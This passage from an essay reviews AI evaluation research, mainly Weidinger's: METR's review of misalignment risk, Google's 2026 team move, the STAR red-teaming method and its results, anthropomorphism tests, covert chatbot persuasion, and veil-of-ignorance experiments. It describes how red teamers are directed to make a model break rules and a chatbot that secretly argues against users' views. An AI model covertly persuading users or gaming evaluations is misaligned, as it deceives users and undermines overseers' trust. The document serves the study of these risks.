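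METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, relied on this kind of reasoning in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

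METR's review supports the objection, because limited capability was the main reason for thinking the models safe, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. Whether a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe also depends partly on the defences it would face, since a model that can't break into a well-defended network may still get into a neglected one.

The objection is also about timing, since nobody should release a model to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons. The 2023 framework allows for this by including controlled experiments, forecasts and simulations. But these rely on more assumptions than observing real use does, and the team says that assessments after release come too late to guide development. For catastrophic harms, it makes sense to test capabilities first and use the other layers mainly to decide what to do once a dangerous capability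 appears or evaluators can't rule it out.

### Google's reorganisation in 2026

Weidinger and colleagues also say that companies should give evaluations to skilled, well-staffed teams that are separate from the developers and have enough computing power. They say the results should reach decision-makers early enough to influence their decisions, and companies should be prepared to delay or stop a release.

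Google's plan to move its AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which DIGITIMES dates to early September 2026, is relevant to these conditions. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item, summarises the original report by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, which had reviewed the internal email announcing the change. The team's work covers the first two layers, since it tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff feared for their independence, and told managers that they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

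In 2024 Google had moved staff in the opposite direction. It announced in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google presented closeness to the developers as an advantage, which is some reason to take the staff's worries about distance seriously.

The 2026 move formally increases the separation between evaluators and developers, as the 2023 paper recommended. That separation was meant to stop developers from training models to pass the tests and to make the results more credible. But the evaluators are now in a department responsible for lobbying, which has its own reasons to prefer favorable results, so the move may make their results less credible. Whether the new arrangement meets the 2023 conditions depends on whether the team can still test models before release and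 whether its findings reach someone with the power to delay a release.

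## Studies that bring people into the measurement

Even independent evaluators need valid tests, meaning tests that measure what they are meant to measure. Weidinger has led or co-written several studies in which people attack a model, judge its output or report how it affects them.

### A toxicity score that measures the wrong thing

Many early tests of language models relied on Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments that gives each text a toxicity score. Its makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. But Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that many tests of language models are meant to measure whether a text harms the people it describes. A calm, polite paragraph claiming that some ethnic group is dishonest might drive few readers away and so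 get a low score, but still harm that group.

The tool also ignores the surrounding conversation. If a programmer writes that some experiments have a bug and adds "They should all be killed", the second sentence is harmless in context but looks like a threat on its own.

Rauh and colleagues (Weidinger was sixth of 12 authors) wanted test designers to decide six things in advance: what the harm is, what kind of unfairness it involves, whether a single output can cause it or only a pattern across many outputs, what the context is, who is harmed, and which groups to compare. They applied these questions to 17 existing tests. All were in English, only four looked for outputs that are harmful by themselves, and none directly measured whether a model led to an unfair distribution of jobs, loans or other resources.

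An alternative to a general score is to write specific rules and ask people to make a model break them. Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, again including Weidinger, did this with the DeepMind chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. Rules give the attackers specific targets, but attackers who can choose freely may keep returning to the same easy ones.

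### How STAR directs the attacks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to control where the attacks go. The name stands for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming", and the method has four steps:

1. A program fills in a template with random values. It tells the attacker which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the program also names a target group by race, gender or both.
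2. The attacker picks a topic and talks to the model, for about 16 turns on average.
3. Two annotators who belong to the target group rate whether the model broke the rule, on a four-point scale, and explain why. Medical professionals judge medical dialogues, and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs.
4. If the two ratings are at least two points apart, a third person reads both explanations and gives a rating of their own.

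In January 2024, 313 people produced and judged 8,360 dialogues with a proprietary model. Of these people, 225 attacked the model and 286 judged dialogues, so most did both.

The team then compared samples of its dialogues with two earlier red teaming datasets, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from the hacking conference DEF CON, and with real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. Software grouped all the dialogues into 20 themes by similarity.

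| Dialogues | Three most common themes | Share in those themes |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; sexual or creative writing; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice; software and images; refusals | 55% |

STAR's attackers mostly targeted the areas their instructions specified, so the method does give evaluators control. It did not produce more varied attacks, since its dialogues were at least as concentrated as those in the other datasets. The exact shares depend on how the software defined the themes, and the datasets came from different models and tasks, so small differences mean little.

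The last row is more troubling for red teaming in general. About 30% of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of STAR's dialogues and an even smaller share of Anthropic's and DEF CON's. People who set out to break a model seem to find different failures from those that annoy its ordinary users, so a developer needs to know about both.

### What matching the annotators changed

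To test the effect of matching annotators to the target group, the team also had people from outside the group judge some of the dialogues. For hate speech, annotators from the target group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives the combined rate for outsiders as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, so the separate figures are safer to use.

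The written explanations suggest why the groups differed. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Each group flagged things the other tended not to, so a higher rate of violations doesn't by itself prove better judgement. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a slur targets have the strongest claim to say whether it offends them, which is a moral reason for matching in addition to the statistical one.

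Matching attackers to the group they targeted made no significant difference to how often their attacks succeeded. The team had expected people to write more realistic attacks on their own group because they know the stereotypes about it. If this result holds elsewhere, developers can avoid asking people to do the unpleasant work of writing abuse about their own group.

Because the program combined race and gender at random, the team could also check whether the model treated some combinations worse than either label alone would predict. In simplified form, the statistical model was:

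log-odds of a violation = a + b(race) + c(gender) + d(race and gender together)

If *d* is zero, adding the effects of race and gender is enough to explain the results. Including *d* significantly improved the fit for both hate speech and stereotypes. The model was no more likely to break the rules about any one race or gender overall, so a test that checked race and gender separately would have missed that it produced more stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men.

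An annotator can speak for a group only to a limited extent. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that two people of the same race and gender may reasonably disagree about whether an ambiguous answer is harmful, and that one person's view can change over time. STAR's annotators disagreed, scoring 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Some disputes were about the instructions, such as whether a stereotype in a fictional story counts. The third rating helps explain such disputes, but a developer who needs a yes or no still has to overrule at least one annotator.

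### Measuring how human a chatbot seems

Some effects appear only over a conversation. One is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a machine. The 2021 classification had already listed unsafe reliance on human-like systems as a risk. *All Too Human?*, a 2024 paper by Akbulut, Weidinger and three others, distinguished between a system that describes itself in human terms and one that behaves towards the user as a person would. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report to which Weidinger contributed, also examines anthropomorphism, along with trust and privacy. It covers assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user, who may have to trust them with a lot of personal information.

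Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, turned these ideas into a test, with Weidinger as the last of ten authors. They chose 14 behaviours of four kinds:

- claims to be a person, such as having childhood memories
- claims to have emotions, desires or other inner states
- claims to have a body
- attempts to build a relationship, such as showing empathy or affirming the user's feelings

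Hiring people for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive, so a language model played the user. It held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four systems, on subjects ranging from burnout to holiday plans. Three other models judged every reply, and a behaviour counted as present if two of them agreed. Software counted words such as "I" and "we".

The four systems, all from 2024, behaved alike. They often tried to build a relationship and used the first person, particularly in conversations about friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed many of them.

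To check whether these behaviours affect people, the team asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developers had instructed one version to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. The first version averaged 4 on a five-point scale of how human it seemed, and the second averaged 3.25. People who had used the first version were also more likely to describe it in human terms.

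This is better validation than most automated tests get, but it supports a narrow conclusion. The two versions differed in many behaviours at once, so nobody can tell whether empathy, pronouns or invented memories made the difference. They also differed more than two ordinary chatbots would. Seeing a chatbot as human isn't itself a harm. To show harm, researchers would have to test whether these users trusted bad advice, disclosed more about themselves or became dependent, which would probably require observing them for longer than 20 minutes.

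### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers outside Weidinger's teams have since shown how much the setting of such an experiment matters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers, mainly, it seems, because they supply more information, faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length.

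The people in these conversations had agreed to a discussion openly meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

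Velez and colleagues conclude that short survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a political argument. That is a good reason to study ordinary use, as Weidinger's 2023 framework recommends. But the experiment doesn't show that persuasion weakens with time, because the two treatments also differed in openness and intensity. Someone who rarely mentioned the policy would have received few covert arguments. The result also concerns only one political issue, so it is little evidence of how an AI companion might influence a lonely person who talks to it every night and wants its advice.

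### Choosing rules from behind a veil

After offence, attachment or persuasion has been measured, someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. STAR gives part of that decision to the people with the most at stake. In a study of how to choose general principles for AI, Weidinger and a different team instead hid from participants what they had at stake.

The "veil of ignorance" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth or status in it. They would have a reason to be fair to everyone because they couldn't favour themselves. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, compare this to asking a friend to cut a cake without telling them which slice will be theirs.

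Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, used a game to study how people choose principles for an AI assistant. Each participant played in a group of four, harvesting trees for a cash bonus. Some fields had many trees and others few. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the rich fields, or help the players who were worst off. Half of the participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others did not. The other three players were computer programs, though in most versions of the game participants believed they were people.

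A purely selfish player behind the veil has a reason to choose the first principle. With an equal chance of getting each field, the player's expected harvest is:

E = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) / 4

so the principle that produces the largest total also produces the largest expected bonus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fields yield 2, 4, 10 and 16 trees, and the assistant can add eight trees in the rich fields or four in the poor ones. The expected harvest is then 10 under the first principle and 9 under the second. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that people behind the veil would maximise the total. Rawls predicted that they would protect the worst-off.

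The team recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five versions of the experiment.

| Version | People recruited | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst-off (odds ratio) | Effect of the veil on keeping a choice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 | Not significant |
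| Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | 235 | Not significant | Not significant |

An odds ratio above 1 means the veil made the choice more likely. For example, if 40% of people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean about 63% did so behind the veil. The large figure for the basic game is imprecise, and the two bigger studies are a better guide. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, reports that the effect on people's choices held in all five versions, but it was not significant in the last one.

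After the game, participants learned that they would have a new field in a hypothetical further round, and chose again. The last column of the table covers people who could now earn more by switching principles. In the larger repeat, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the total, about three in ten kept their choice, with or without the veil. So the veil made only the choice to help the worst-off more stable.

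### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues favour the explanation that people help the worst-off because they think it is fair, rather than because they fear ending up worst off themselves. In the basic game, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views.

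This comparison favours the fairness explanation. Participants explained their choices after seeing the result, so some may have chosen a cautious option and then found a respectable reason for it. A general question about willingness to take risks also measures people's motives much less directly than asking them to explain the choice itself. The veil still had an effect when participants knew that the other players were programs, to whom nobody owes fairness, so caution mattered more than the headline figures suggest. Even in that version, talk of fairness predicted people's choices better than their attitudes to risk did, so both motives probably played a part.

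### From a game to AI policy

The experiments are good evidence that people choose different principles for an AI system when they don't know how they will be affected, but much weaker evidence about which principles real systems should follow. The harvest bonus was at most £1.50, and the basic game took about 11 minutes. Everyone could also see exactly who would gain from each principle, whereas in real policy people disagree about what a rule will do as well as whether its effects are fair.

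The game also offered only two options. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which 34 groups of five students compared four principles of distribution, first individually and then as a group. Frohlich's experiments found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and otherwise maximises the total. Some people who chose to help the worst-off in Weidinger's game might have preferred that compromise if it had been available.

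Rawls's theory goes beyond distribution and requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains. A harvesting game can't show what people would choose when an AI system threatens privacy or free speech, where there may be nothing to divide.

Weidinger and Gabriel claim fairly little for the method. They told the magazine Nautilus that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles, and that "democratically legitimate avenues are required" to settle them, though they still thought helping the worst-off was a good starting point. A citizens' panel could reasonably use the veil as part of such a process, for example as an exercise before debating a rule. The panel would also need to hear from people who know how the rule would affect them, because a person behind the veil can only guess at harms they have never experienced.

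Once people have agreed on a principle, evaluators still have to find out whether an AI system can apply it. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2022), Weidinger, Madeline Reinecke and Julia Haas proposed borrowing from developmental psychology, which studies how children acquire moral abilities. Evaluators would break moral ability into smaller capacities and test for each. One test might check whether a system treats an accident differently from deliberate harm. A language model's training text may include the psychologists' stories along with the expected answers, so evaluators would need new cases to tell moral understanding from memory.
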